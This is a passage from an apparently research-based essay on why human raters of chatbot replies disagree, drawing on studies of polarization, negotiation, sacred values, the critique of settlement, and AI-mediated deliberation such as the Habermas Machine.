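The neutral students' guesses suggest that a developer who takes no side in a dispute may still greatly overestimate how far apart two groups of raters are, so it is safer to measure the gap than to guess it. Participants also rated political ideology as a stronger influence on other people, including those on their own side, than on themselves. They attributed the other side's different view of the facts to bias, when that view could have been the source of the disagreement.

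The samples were small and came from a mostly liberal campus, and students may hold milder views than the wider public. Some participants may have described a stereotypical conservative when asked to describe the average one. Robinson and colleagues respond that even the most committed partisans in their samples were less extreme than people had guessed. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) later extended the idea to affirmative action. They expected to find more common ground than either side recognised, but accepted that the sides also had important differences in priorities and ideology.

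Telling people about the bias may help. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist* describes experiments by Rodríguez and Halperin in which some European participants read about *naive realism*, the tendency to believe that you see the world objectively and that people who disagree must be biased. Afterwards, they reported more acceptance of Moroccan immigrants' cultural differences than a control group did. This change in reported attitudes doesn't show that the participants got better at guessing what immigrants thought.

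These findings seem to contradict those of Marti and colleagues, whose participants wrongly assumed that most people shared their ideas about penguins and politicians. Robinson and colleagues suggest an explanation. People constantly hear opposing views on issues such as abortion, often from the most committed partisans, and come to expect large differences. Without public debate, it may not occur to them that anyone sees the matter differently. Raters may therefore overestimate how much they disagree about a reply on abortion, and may not notice that they mean different things by "helpful".

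Correcting false polarization would also leave part of the abortion dispute unresolved. In a separate questionnaire for members of campus groups, both sides rated general philosophical beliefs as the strongest influence on their views, averaging 5.8 and 5.6 out of 7. People who learn that their opponents also expect more deaths may become more willing to talk to them. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the two sides could agree on preventing unwanted pregnancies and on workplace day care. The two sides might still disagree about whether abortion should be legal.

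### When policies converge and judgments don't

People can also keep disagreeing after they come to share the same principles. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond proposed in 1965 that some conflicts are purely cognitive, meaning they arise from how people use information, not from their motives or values. A person's *policy* is the weight they give to each piece of information, or *cue*. For a rater, the cues might be a reply's accuracy and warmth.

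Hammond and his colleague Berndt Brehmer studied such conflicts with an experiment in several steps:

1. Two people separately learn to solve a judgment problem, but the researchers train them to rely on different cues.
2. The pair then works on new problems together, without knowing that their training differed.
3. For each problem, they judge alone, tell each other their answers and discuss any difference until they accept a joint answer.
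4. Each person privately judges the problem again.
5. If the problem has a correct answer, the researchers reveal it.

The private judgments show whether people have changed their minds or have only given way in the discussion. A formula then separates two sources of disagreement:

r = G × R₁ × R₂

Here r is the correlation between the two people's judgments. G measures how similar their policies are, and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own policy. The full formula has another term for patterns the fitted policies miss, but researchers often assume this term is zero. The numbers below are invented.

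| | Similarity (G) | Consistency (R₁ and R₂) | Agreement (r) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before discussion | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| After discussion | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| After practice with the new policy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Brehmer found that as pairs worked together, their policies became more alike, but they still disagreed almost as much as before because they applied those policies less consistently. They abandoned their old policies faster than they mastered new ones. The discussion had removed most of the difference between their policies, but to the participants it would have looked as if it had failed.

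A developer who clarifies a guideline and measures again could make the same mistake. Raters who have accepted a new definition of "harmful" may apply it unevenly for the first hundred items. Showing them some items twice would reveal this, because they would sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. They need practice, a checklist or clearer examples rather than more debate about the definition. The formula also allows for false agreement, in which inconsistent people with different policies happen to give the same answer.

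Brehmer also found that people agreed less when the cues predicted the correct answer poorly, because they became less consistent. When pairs received no feedback on whether they were right, they tended to compromise, which reduced conflict without visibly reducing accuracy. Most disputed preference data also lack this feedback, since nobody can tell raters which reply was better. Raters who agree after a discussion may therefore have compromised only because it was the easiest way to finish.

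Hammond and Brehmer tried to help by showing people their own policies. Their computer program, POLICY, displayed the weights each person used and let them see how changing the weights would affect the conflict. This feedback sped up agreement in some early research, but later results were mixed. In one experiment, feedback made groups more consistent without increasing agreement, and in another, sharing the feedback increased agreement but not accuracy. Holzworth found in 1983 that a mediator made no significant difference, while a more predictable task did increase agreement.

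This research has two relevant limits. Most of the experiments used pairs whose differences the researchers had created, although Brehmer reported similar results for real policy problems. Hammond also deliberately left values out, though he recognised that a cognitive difference can become a conflict of motives and values whose origin is then very hard to detect.

### Which conditions hold for raters

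The negotiators and partners in these experiments differ from most raters in ways that affect whether clarification will work.

| Condition that helps | Does it hold for raters? |
|---|---|
| The two sides' aims are compatible on at least some points | Sometimes, but the developer has to find out |
| People learn each other's priorities early | Rarely, because most raters work alone |
| They can combine several issues or propose new options | Rarely, because most raters choose between two fixed replies |
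| They gain or lose from the result | Usually not, unless they also use the system or work in an affected trade |
| They can apply a shared policy consistently | Partly, and practice should help |

When raters never meet, a developer can partly make up for the lack of conversation by showing them a short statement of the other side's reasons and adding a third reply that tries to satisfy both. Thompson and Hastie's negotiators learned by interacting and could presumably ask about whatever confused them, while a written statement covers only the questions the developer thought of.

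Clearing up a misunderstanding has less predictable effects when the people involved don't bear the outcome. A rater with nothing to lose has little reason to bluff or defend a demand, so a false conflict may be easier to clear up than one between a publisher and its readers. But such a rater can also accept a definition or a compromise without having to live with it. In *Conflicts* (1969), Deutsch praised open communication for reducing misunderstandings, but warned that cooperative people may reach "premature agreement" before exposing their underlying differences. Raters who want to finish a batch have even less reason to look for those differences.

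Raters' agreement may also be poor evidence of what the people affected by the system would want. Two raters might agree that "harmful" should mean likely injury, even though neither is a patient who needs a warning that this definition leaves out. A small panel of patients and doctors who draft the written principles together would meet more of the conditions in the table. They could explain their priorities, propose new wording and trade one rule for another, and the result would affect them.

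## Conflicts that more communication does not end

A panel of patients and doctors could explain their priorities to one another, agree on every definition and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell seriously ill people their chances of survival if they haven't asked. Some members might put honesty first and others kindness. More discussion could help them describe the disagreement without bringing them closer to resolving it.

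### Scarce goods and opposed values

Aubert (1963), in *Competition and dissensus*, distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of values. As Druckman and Wall (2017) explain in *A Treasure Trove of Insights*, a review of six decades of research, people competing for something scarce often settle their conflict of interest by bargaining. They debate a conflict of values but rarely settle it by bargaining, because it may involve their identity as well as their opinion.

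Compromise suits competition better than value conflict because competitors usually want more of the same thing and can divide it. A publisher and its readers can agree that a chatbot may retell half an article, so that each side gets part of what it wants. But suppose one rater thinks a chatbot should correct anyone who says the Earth is 6,000 years old, and another thinks it should leave religious teachings alone. If the chatbot corrected every second user who said this, each rater would object to a different half of the replies, and neither could defend the rule.

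Real disputes often mix the two types. Illes (2021), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, a study of mediation, notes that people who argue over money may also disagree about the right way to share it. Even a conflict that people can bargain over can be hard to settle. *Resolving conflicts of interest and ideologies*, a simulation of political decision-making, varied the two sources of conflict separately, with 12 pairs of participants in each combination. Pairs with a larger conflict of interest took longer, allocated less of the available money and left more disputes unresolved.

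### Two trucks and one road

People may also know exactly what the other side wants and still fail to agree. Deutsch and Krauss (1962) studied this with a game in *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*. As PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) describes it, two players each run a trucking company and earn more the faster they deliver their goods. The short route has a one-lane road that both trucks need. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a player loses 10 cents on each trip by the long route, so both do better if they share the short one.

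In some games, one or both players also controlled a gate on the short route. Acme, for example, could close its gate and force Bolt's truck to back up. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that players had the most difficulty agreeing when both could threaten each other, and somewhat less when only one could. Only players who had no way to threaten each other maximized their earnings.

Deutsch and Krauss then gave players headphones so they could talk. According to lowstuffs (2011), a blog that summarizes the study, this made no significant difference to their earnings, and those who said more didn't earn more. One likely reason is that there was little to clarify, since both players could see the problem. They lacked a reason to trust each other to share the road, and a player who controls a gate can use a conversation to repeat the threat. Still, talking may have had an effect that the study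 didn't detect, and with only cents at stake, some players may have cared more about winning than about money.

Later research suggests that what people say matters more than how much they say. Druckman and Wall describe a 1981 experiment in which a plain promise to cooperate worked better than silence or a promise to cooperate only if the other side did. In Deutsch's earlier games, players trusted each other more when they could both state their intentions and agree on what would happen if someone broke their word. Threats can help by making a position clear, but they can also provoke contempt and moral indignation.

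Revealing too much information can even make it harder to coordinate on an agreement. Druckman and Wall cite experiments that found this with role reversal, an exercise in which people present the other side's case.

Ordinary raters can't threaten each other the way players in the trucking experiment could with their gates. But if a developer invites publishers and readers to draft a rule together, the publishers may threaten to sue and the readers may threaten to switch to another chatbot. The trucking results suggest that having both sides suspend those threats would help more than scheduling another meeting.

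### Discussing values or setting them aside

When a dispute involves both interests and values, a mediator can try two nearly opposite approaches. *Facilitation* has people discuss their values before they negotiate, so that they understand each other. *Delinking* separates the interests from the values and has people negotiate over the interests alone.

*Value Differences and Conflict Resolution* (Druckman, Broome and Korper, 1988) compared pairs who had discussed their values beforehand, pairs who had set their values aside, and pairs whose interests followed directly from values they had not explored. The first two groups reached more resolutions than the third and viewed the negotiating climate more favorably. The pairs who had discussed their values were also more cooperative than those who had set them aside. So discussing a value difference can help people settle a dispute, even if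 the difference remains.

A follow-up, also titled *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution* (1991), varied how familiar the negotiators were with each other and how much they liked each other. Reducing either one made people less willing to compromise. The researchers suggest that the earlier discussions may have worked by producing familiarity and liking rather than by improving understanding. If so, a written statement of the other side's reasons may help raters much less than a conversation would, because an anonymous paragraph gives them little chance to get to know or like its writer.

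*Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) combined the results of bargaining experiments and found that how people prepared had one of the two largest effects on their willingness to yield (a correlation of 0.39). Those who studied the issues gave more ground than those who planned a strategy, which they usually did with their own side. This favours learning about a dispute before taking a position, although some of those who studied the issues did so only with their own group.

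Druckman also examined why the size of the issues at stake had a strong effect in some experiments and a weak one in others. The 1988 study found a strong effect when it compared positions explicitly tied to broad ideologies with positions that were not. Another experiment found a weak effect when it compared larger and smaller ideological differences. Stating the link to an ideology may therefore matter more than how far apart the ideologies are. This is a possible drawback of asking raters for written reasons, because a rater who has just justified a choice with a moral principle may defend it more firmly than one who only clicked on a reply.

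### Interventions for interests and for values

Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, compared negotiations about interests with negotiations about values, under high or low time pressure. People reached an early deadlock more often when they had plenty of time, and the deadlock changed how they negotiated afterwards. According to Harinck (2008), in *Take a break or not*, people usually begin by making threats or arguing for their own interests, and cooperate only once they realize that this is making the conflict worse. Extra time therefore doesn't guarantee progress, but an early deadlock doesn't mean that talking has failed.

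Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter*, tested three negotiation interventions. They assigned 127 pairs to a conflict over either resources or values and to one of four conditions, with about 16 pairs per group.

| Intervention | What it involved | Result in value conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Negotiating as usual | Lower joint outcomes than in resource conflicts |
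| Other-affirmation | Listing the other person's good qualities, unrelated to the disputed values | Higher joint outcomes than in resource conflicts |
| Shared identity | Stressing what the two people had in common | No improvement |
| Transaction costs | Considering the costs of the dispute | No improvement |

People who had listed the other person's good qualities became more concerned with their own goals but defended their opinions less, so they were apparently not just giving in to be nice. Because the list contained no new information about the dispute, it is unlikely to have worked by clearing up a misunderstanding about the issue. The reversal needs more testing, since each group had so few pairs. In a follow-up, *Values and interests*, Harinck and Druckman found that combining an implicit form of affirmation with a directive mediator produced the best joint outcomes, so how well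 the method works seems to depend on how people use it.

*Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) tested another intervention with 253 people. Each participant managed a travel company that had to agree with another company on four of twelve hotel sites. Some participants learned that their company preferred central sites because it valued the environment, and others learned that it preferred them because its customers wanted nightlife. The other company, which was simulated, preferred remote sites. Participants exchanged offers with it for up to three rounds, and the other company's last offer was always the best deal for both sides.

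Half of the participants also read advice to be collaborative, curious and creative. The table shows satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the 191 participants who reached the best deal. The trade-off score covers all 253 participants. It is the amount the other side gained from a participant's offers divided by the amount the participant gave up in making them, so a score above 1 means that the two sides gained overall.

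| Motive | Advice | Satisfaction | Trade-off score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Customers' wishes | No | 5.47 | 0.67 |
| Customers' wishes | Yes | 5.32 | 0.81 |
| Values | No | 4.79 | 0.71 |
| Values | Yes | 5.22 | 0.67 |

Without the advice, people who negotiated over values were less happy than the others with the same deal. The advice removed most of that gap but did not make them better at trading. The average score was below 1 in every group. The researchers had also expected people with a value motive to trade less well than the others, as in earlier studies, but found no significant difference.

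Advice about attitude can make people happier with a rule without improving the rule, so a developer should not treat their satisfaction as a sign that they have found a good one.

Schuster and colleagues report that in the earlier studies, people negotiating over values saw a clash even where their values were largely compatible. They also missed opportunities for trade-offs after learning the other side's priorities, whereas Thompson and Hastie's negotiators did better when they understood the other side.

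People who negotiated over values proposed more compromises (sites that neither side preferred) than the others did, an average of 2.7 of their eight proposals against 1.7, which does not fit well with Aubert's distinction. Schuster and colleagues suggest that such people try to limit the harm on every issue instead of looking for the best overall deal. Value conflicts can therefore end in compromise, but the compromise may be worse for both sides than a trade.

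### What mediators report

Illes and her colleagues interviewed 19 professional mediators in the Netherlands about value conflicts they had handled. Six cases ended in compromise and one without agreement. The other 12 produced or were expected to produce what the researchers call new norms, concrete rules for behaviour that both sides accept.

In one case, a Dutch family complained about late-night noise from their Russian neighbours, who often had relatives to stay. The Russian family agreed to announce visits in advance, and the Dutch family agreed to say when the noise bothered them. Neither family had to change its view of what makes a good neighbour. But the Dutch family turned out not to mind the noise much and to be angry about the lack of warning. The dispute may therefore have been partly a misunderstanding, which would make it an easier case than a dispute between people who want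 opposite rules.

The mediators recommended discussing values without dwelling on them. Some thought that ordinary bargaining would fail because people would refuse to give up part of a value. One avoided a style of mediation that explores people's deepest beliefs, fearing it would make them hold their positions more firmly. The mediators were relying on memory and may remember their successes better than their failures, but their accounts support the idea that either ignoring a value conflict or examining it at length can make it harder to settle.

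The Consensus Building Institute's *How to negotiate when values are at stake* recommends that each side in a values conflict aim to describe the other's view accurately, without having to sympathize with it. A developer could use this as a test by asking each rater to state the opposing view in words that its supporters accept. If both sides can do that and still choose different replies, explaining the views again is unlikely to end the disagreement.

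### Offers that increase opposition

Some people find a compromise less acceptable when they are offered a better deal. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises. The researchers classed people as *moral absolutists* if they rejected any trade over the issue, no matter how much their own people would benefit. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and most of the refugees.

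Each participant judged one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One deal for students would create two states, with Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The table compares absolutists' reactions to the basic deal with their reactions to the two versions that added to it.

| Addition to the deal | Reaction of absolutist students |
|---|---|
| Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | More anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition |
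| Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank | Less anger and disgust |

The money reduced opposition among students who opposed the deal but were not absolutists, as one might expect. The same contrast between absolutists and other opponents appeared among settlers. A material benefit made the deal worse for absolutists even when it was not a payment, as in one version that promised settlers a life free from war and terrorism.

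The symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust. Among absolutist settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter, although the evidence for a change in their average support was only borderline (p about 0.06). People did not become more confident that the deal would succeed, so they seem to have responded to the other side giving up something it held sacred rather than to better prospects for themselves.

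This kind of conflict is hard to resolve through clarification because many clarifications are about consequences. Suppose a rater objects on religious grounds to a chatbot that writes jokes about a prophet. The developer could report that the jokes entertain thousands of users and harm nobody. That may persuade someone who was worried about harm, but someone who considers the jokes a desecration might be more offended that the developer weighed desecration against entertainment.

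### How strong is the evidence on sacred values?

In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people abandoned supposedly sacred commitments fairly easily. Some researchers therefore call such values "pseudosacred" and think people will compromise if they are offered enough. Ginges and colleagues respond that they studied people living through the dispute and used realistic deals. That makes their participants' anger more convincing, but the deals were still hypothetical, and people may react differently to an offer they can accept.

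The researchers also couldn't assign people to hold sacred values. Absolutists may have differed from the others in other ways that affected their reaction, such as how much they trusted whoever was offering the money. The researchers assigned the deals at random, so they can attribute the extra anger to the added benefit. It is less certain that sacredness explains why absolutists and the others reacted in opposite ways.

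Some of the mediators' experience supports the sceptics. A few mentioned threatening to end the mediation or take the matter to court, which would cost the parties money. According to Illes, such tactics tended to work, though research on sacred values predicts that they should backfire. She suggests that some parties may really have been fighting over resources and using values as an argument, or that the threat let them concede without losing face. A claim that something is sacred therefore does not establish a value conflict. A developer could ask, as Ginges and colleagues did, whether any benefit would change the rater's mind, but a rater with something to gain could answer strategically.

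The same research group has reported similar results elsewhere. In a piece for the Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran writes that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him saying that this happens even with issues that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These findings cover more cases, but replication by researchers outside the group would be stronger evidence.

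In six preregistered studies on abortion, gun rights and political parties, Gershon (2023) found that people preferred harming their own side to giving even minimal support to the opposing one. In an experiment with real consequences, they chose to take more than three times as much from their own group as they would otherwise have had to give to the other. They did this even though they believed their own group used money more effectively. The studies didn't test whether payments increase opposition, but they suggest that people in a value dispute may reject the option that harms their own side less because of what choosing it seems to endorse.

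Talk can still help if it gives people another way to honour the same value. Atran and Axelrod argue in *Reframing Sacred Values* that reframing can overcome some of the barriers in these disputes. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "the sanctity of marriage", which people can interpret as ruling out same-sex marriage or as compatible with it. Someone who adopts the more inclusive reading can change position without giving up the principle. But others may see that reading as a betrayal of the principle, and the conflict is then over what the principle should mean.

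### From negotiators to raters

The experiments point to several conditions under which further clarification is likely to fail. The examples with raters are invented.

| Condition | Example with raters |
|---|---|
| Each side understands the other, but they want incompatible things | Both can explain why the other would or wouldn't correct a religious user, and neither changes their choice |
| One side can punish the other | A publisher threatens to sue while a panel drafts a rule on news articles |
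| A position allows no exchange | A rater would reject jokes about a prophet whatever the benefits |
| The discussion ties a choice to identity | Raters learn that a disputed item divides believers from atheists and start defending their group |
| The information reveals another difference | Raters see the earlier part of a conversation and disagree about whether it excuses an insult |

These conditions are easier to establish in a negotiation than in a rating task. Many negotiators in the experiments were playing a role, which can change the result. Druckman describes a 1971 study in which people conceded more on central issues than on minor ones when they spoke for themselves, but did the opposite when they played a role. He also compares two experiments on how the distance between positions affects compromise. The effect was large when people brought their own views on social issues and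 small when the researchers had trained them to hold a position. Role-played value conflicts may therefore understate how firmly raters hold their own values.

Other differences make raters more flexible than negotiators. In some of the experiments Druckman reviews, people compromised less in front of an audience from their own side. An anonymous rater has no audience and can change an answer without losing face. Most raters also don't have to live with the result, whereas the settlers and refugees in Ginges and colleagues' surveys would have had to. The findings on sacred values probably apply best to items about disputes that raters are already part of, such as those over abortion or their own religion, and hardly at all to items about how long an answer about necklaces should be.

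Negotiation studies also usually measure success by agreements or joint gains, while preference data record which reply each person thinks is better. The Dutch and Russian families could settle their dispute without sharing a view of family life. If a panel accepts a rule about religious users despite similar disagreement, the developer can train a chatbot to follow the rule, but shouldn't relabel the members' earlier choices as if they had all come to prefer it.

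## How the search for agreement can hide what is at stake

When a panel accepts a rule about religious users, anyone who reads only the rule sees an agreement but can't tell who conceded or whether the members understand the rule the same way. A developer can produce this kind of agreement without meaning to deceive anyone, by defining a disputed word, choosing a phrase that suits both sides or urging people to settle.

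### Deciding a value question with a definition

In some arguments, people use a word in conflicting ways because they disagree about how they ought to use it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. Both know exactly how hot it is. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is "spicy", so whoever wins the argument about the word also decides whether to add more spice.

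The two philosophers explain the argument in three steps:

1. Oscar and Callie draw the line for "spicy" at different points, so each says something true by their own standard.
2. By using the word that way, each also recommends their standard to the other.
3. The recommendations conflict, because the cooks can't both apply the word to this chili and refuse to apply it.

People can therefore mean different things by a word and still really disagree. The stakes are higher in another of their examples, about whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations and counts as torture any severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department and counts only pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. Both are right by their own definitions. But someone who uses the narrower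 definition in a debate about the treatment of prisoners also conveys that waterboarding is acceptable.

*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) separates disputes about how people do use a word from disputes about how they should use it. This distinction matters for guidelines. If a rater doesn't know what the company means by "safe", a definition answers their question, but it only overrules a rater who already knows and thinks the company should mean something else.

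Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over what a word should mean is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two raters could share a definition of "safe" and disagree about whether safety matters more than candour. People can also argue about a word when little depends on it, as they do about whether Missouri is in the Midwest. More depends on a safety label because it affects what a model learns.

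### A guideline that calls deflection safe

Some DICES raters labelled deflection unsafe, and Oesterling and colleagues recommend refining the policy or giving explicit guidance on such cases. Suppose a developer follows this advice by adding a sentence to the guidelines: "A reply that changes the subject without endorsing the user's false claim is safe." The table gives invented results for 100 raters who judge one such reply before and after the change.

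| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raters who label the reply safe | 60 | 97 |
| Chance that two random raters give the same label | 52% | 94% |
| Raters who think the chatbot should have corrected the user | 40 | 40 |

Nearly all the raters followed the new sentence's instruction on how to label the reply, but it didn't persuade any of them that the reply was good. Most developers would see only the first two rows, because they wouldn't ask the question in the third.

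The developer could have written the opposite rule, that a reply is unsafe if it leaves a false claim unchallenged. Agreement might have risen just as much, so the score can't show which rule is better.

The company may be entitled to make this choice, especially if it wants raters to apply its own standards. But it should record the choice as a decision and note that 40 raters would have chosen differently. It could also ask raters separately whether a reply follows the guideline and whether the guideline should allow it. Answers to the second question would record the disagreement that no longer appears in the labels.

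### Wording that both sides can accept

A developer can also get agreement by using less precise wording. Suppose a panel of ten is divided over whether a chatbot should correct religious claims about the age of the Earth. Someone proposes the sentence "The chatbot should be truthful while respecting users' beliefs," and all ten sign it. Members who want corrections take it to mean that the chatbot must correct users politely. The others take it to mean that the chatbot must not state falsehoods itself but may leave users' beliefs uncorrected.

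Vague wording is sometimes legitimate because it lets people act together on the cases they agree about and leave the rest for later. Diplomats can come back to a phrase they left open in a treaty, but a chatbot has to reply to the next user who says the Earth is 6,000 years old. In practice, the reading will depend on who or what labels the training examples. That could be a contract worker who has never met the panel or a language model that ranks replies against the sentence, and the panel's members may never find out which reading was used.

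### The case against settling

*Alternative dispute resolution* covers methods such as mediation and arbitration that keep disputes out of court. Its most devoted supporters regard settlement as an almost unquestioned good, according to *Three Things To Be Against* (2010). The legal scholar Owen Fiss opposed that view in *Against Settlement* (1984), arguing that settlement is not generally preferable to a court's judgment and that the legal system should not promote it wholesale.

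Fiss objected to treating a lawsuit as a quarrel between two equals. A poor plaintiff may settle for too little because they can't afford to find out how strong their case is, need the money immediately or can't pay for a trial. Unequal wealth affects trials too, but a judge can partly compensate by asking questions or inviting outside groups to take part. Fiss also doubted that anyone could validly consent to a settlement on behalf of a loosely organised group, such as a racial minority.

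His deepest objection was that courts do more than end quarrels. They interpret public values, such as those in a constitution, and try to make the world conform to them. If the two sides in a school segregation case settle, they may have peace without racial equality, and the court never has to say what equality requires. A vague principle for a chatbot has a similar effect. The panel stops arguing, but nobody has ruled on whether the chatbot may leave a falsehood uncorrected, so people who object have no ruling to challenge.

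The anthropologist Laura Nader argued that a preference for harmony can be a form of control. *Controlling Processes* (Nader, 1997) examined how people come to see harmony rather than justice as desirable. *The Underside of Conflict Management* (Nader, 2001) added that alternative dispute resolution denies that the parties have unequal power and ignores social justice. *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power* explains her term *coercive harmony*, meaning pressure on people to limit their disputes. An institution that values harmony above all treats the person who complains as the problem. Raters are vulnerable to this if their pay depends on agreeing with one another, because an honest objection then costs them money.

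The political theorist Chantal Mouffe went further in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), arguing that every consensus is a temporary product of power and excludes somebody. Fiss trusted courts to interpret public values, but Mouffe doubted that any procedure could produce a neutral answer. She wanted opponents to treat each other as adversaries with a right to keep fighting for their views, rather than as enemies. If a company presents its written principles as what all reasonable people want, it leaves those who disagree no legitimate way to object.

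### Replies to the critics

Settlement can also help the weaker side. A trial can take years, and someone who needs money for medical treatment may be better off with a smaller sum now than with a chance of a larger one later. Issacharoff and Klonoff answer Fiss directly in *The Public Value of Settlement*. The balance of power isn't always as he described it, since thousands of people with small claims can pool them in a group lawsuit and hire lawyers who are a match for a large company.

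Nader's own fieldwork complicates her criticism. In her 1990 book *Harmony Ideology*, she described a Zapotec village in Mexico whose people emphasised their harmony partly to protect themselves from interference by the more powerful state.

These examples suggest that the danger depends on what people can do if they refuse to agree. Claimants with good lawyers can go to trial, and villagers can settle disputes in their own way. A rater who can refuse a compromise without losing pay, and whose objection stays on record, is in a much better position than one who has to agree in order to finish the task.

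The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer offer a different reply in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They argue that people can agree about the nature of a dispute without agreeing on the answer. They call this *meta-consensus* and describe three forms of it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Subject | What both sides accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
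| Values | The other side's values are legitimate | Honesty and respect for religion both matter |
| Beliefs | The other side's factual claims are credible | A correction might drive some users away |
| Options | These are the choices in dispute | The chatbot could correct the user, change the subject or ask whether the user wants to discuss it |

A panel could aim for this kind of agreement and leave the final choice to a vote. Mouffe could still object that someone decides which values count as legitimate and which options go on the list. That is true, but a written list at least lets outsiders see what the panel left out.

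### A machine that writes common ground

Google DeepMind has built an AI system that searches for statements people with different political views will endorse. It is known as the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

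1. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system writes new statements that take account of the criticism, and the participants rank those too.

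To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had instructions and a financial incentive, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

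Participants also moved closer together, with group agreement rising by about 8 points on average. A group's agreement score is the larger side's percentage minus the smaller side's, so an 80–20 split scores 60. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in a separate experiment in which 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the cause may be the mediation rather than anything specific to the AI.

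### Did the machine suppress the minority?

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system favored the majority. They converted each text into numbers and used these to place it on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36, so minority opinions had more than their proportional share of the revised text.

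The participants' own opinions moved the other way. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. People may have changed their minds because they heard a better argument, not because they felt pressure. Participants wrote in private, which removes some of the social pressure that worried Nader, and they almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system. But the weight a text gives to the minority is a poor guide to whether the minority's position will survive the process.

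A text's position on the line is also only a rough measure. For participants' written opinions, it explained about 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed. The position can't show whether a statement includes the minority's most important reason or only a polite mention of its existence.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change, which is some evidence that the system doesn't create agreement on everything. Still, participants heard no expert testimony and the system can't check facts, so some participants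 may have converged on a mistake.

The study doesn't show whether people understood the statements in the same way. The developers trained the system to maximise endorsement, and people on opposite sides may both endorse a vague sentence. In 60.3% of discussions, participants reported that their view hadn't changed. In 66.6%, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original text, so both must have been true in at least 27% of discussions. Some of these people may just have found the group's statement better written or more complete. Others may have read it as supporting a view that other members rejected.

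Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they consider the process fair. They call this a form of "settled disagreement". It resembles meta-consensus, and is fine if the statement makes clear what remains in dispute. A developer who treats the endorsements as votes for a single policy would misread them.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that the method could produce short, bland statements in much larger groups. The model that predicts people's rankings may also be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, so their simulated votes could misrepresent them. The essay suggests letting participants see and correct these predictions. It also notes that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues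 that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Those relationships may matter most after the vote, when the losing side has to live with the result.

### Which answers models prefer in a clash of cultures

A language model that helps people find agreement may favor some kinds of compromise over others. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tested 17 models for this on 2,182 everyday dilemmas about subjects such as work and family. Each dilemma came with ten pieces of advice, each reflecting the values of a different group of societies, but the models weren't told which group. A model choosing at random would have picked each group's advice about 10% of the time.

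| Source of the advice | Average share of choices |
|---|---:|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic advice most often, and it also came first in each of the seven subject areas. Rahman and Salam conclude that the models favour egalitarian solutions based on consensus. Assertiveness appeared in only 5.2% of the models' explanations for their choices. A mediator with these preferences might steer people towards compromise when one of them has good reason to stand firm.

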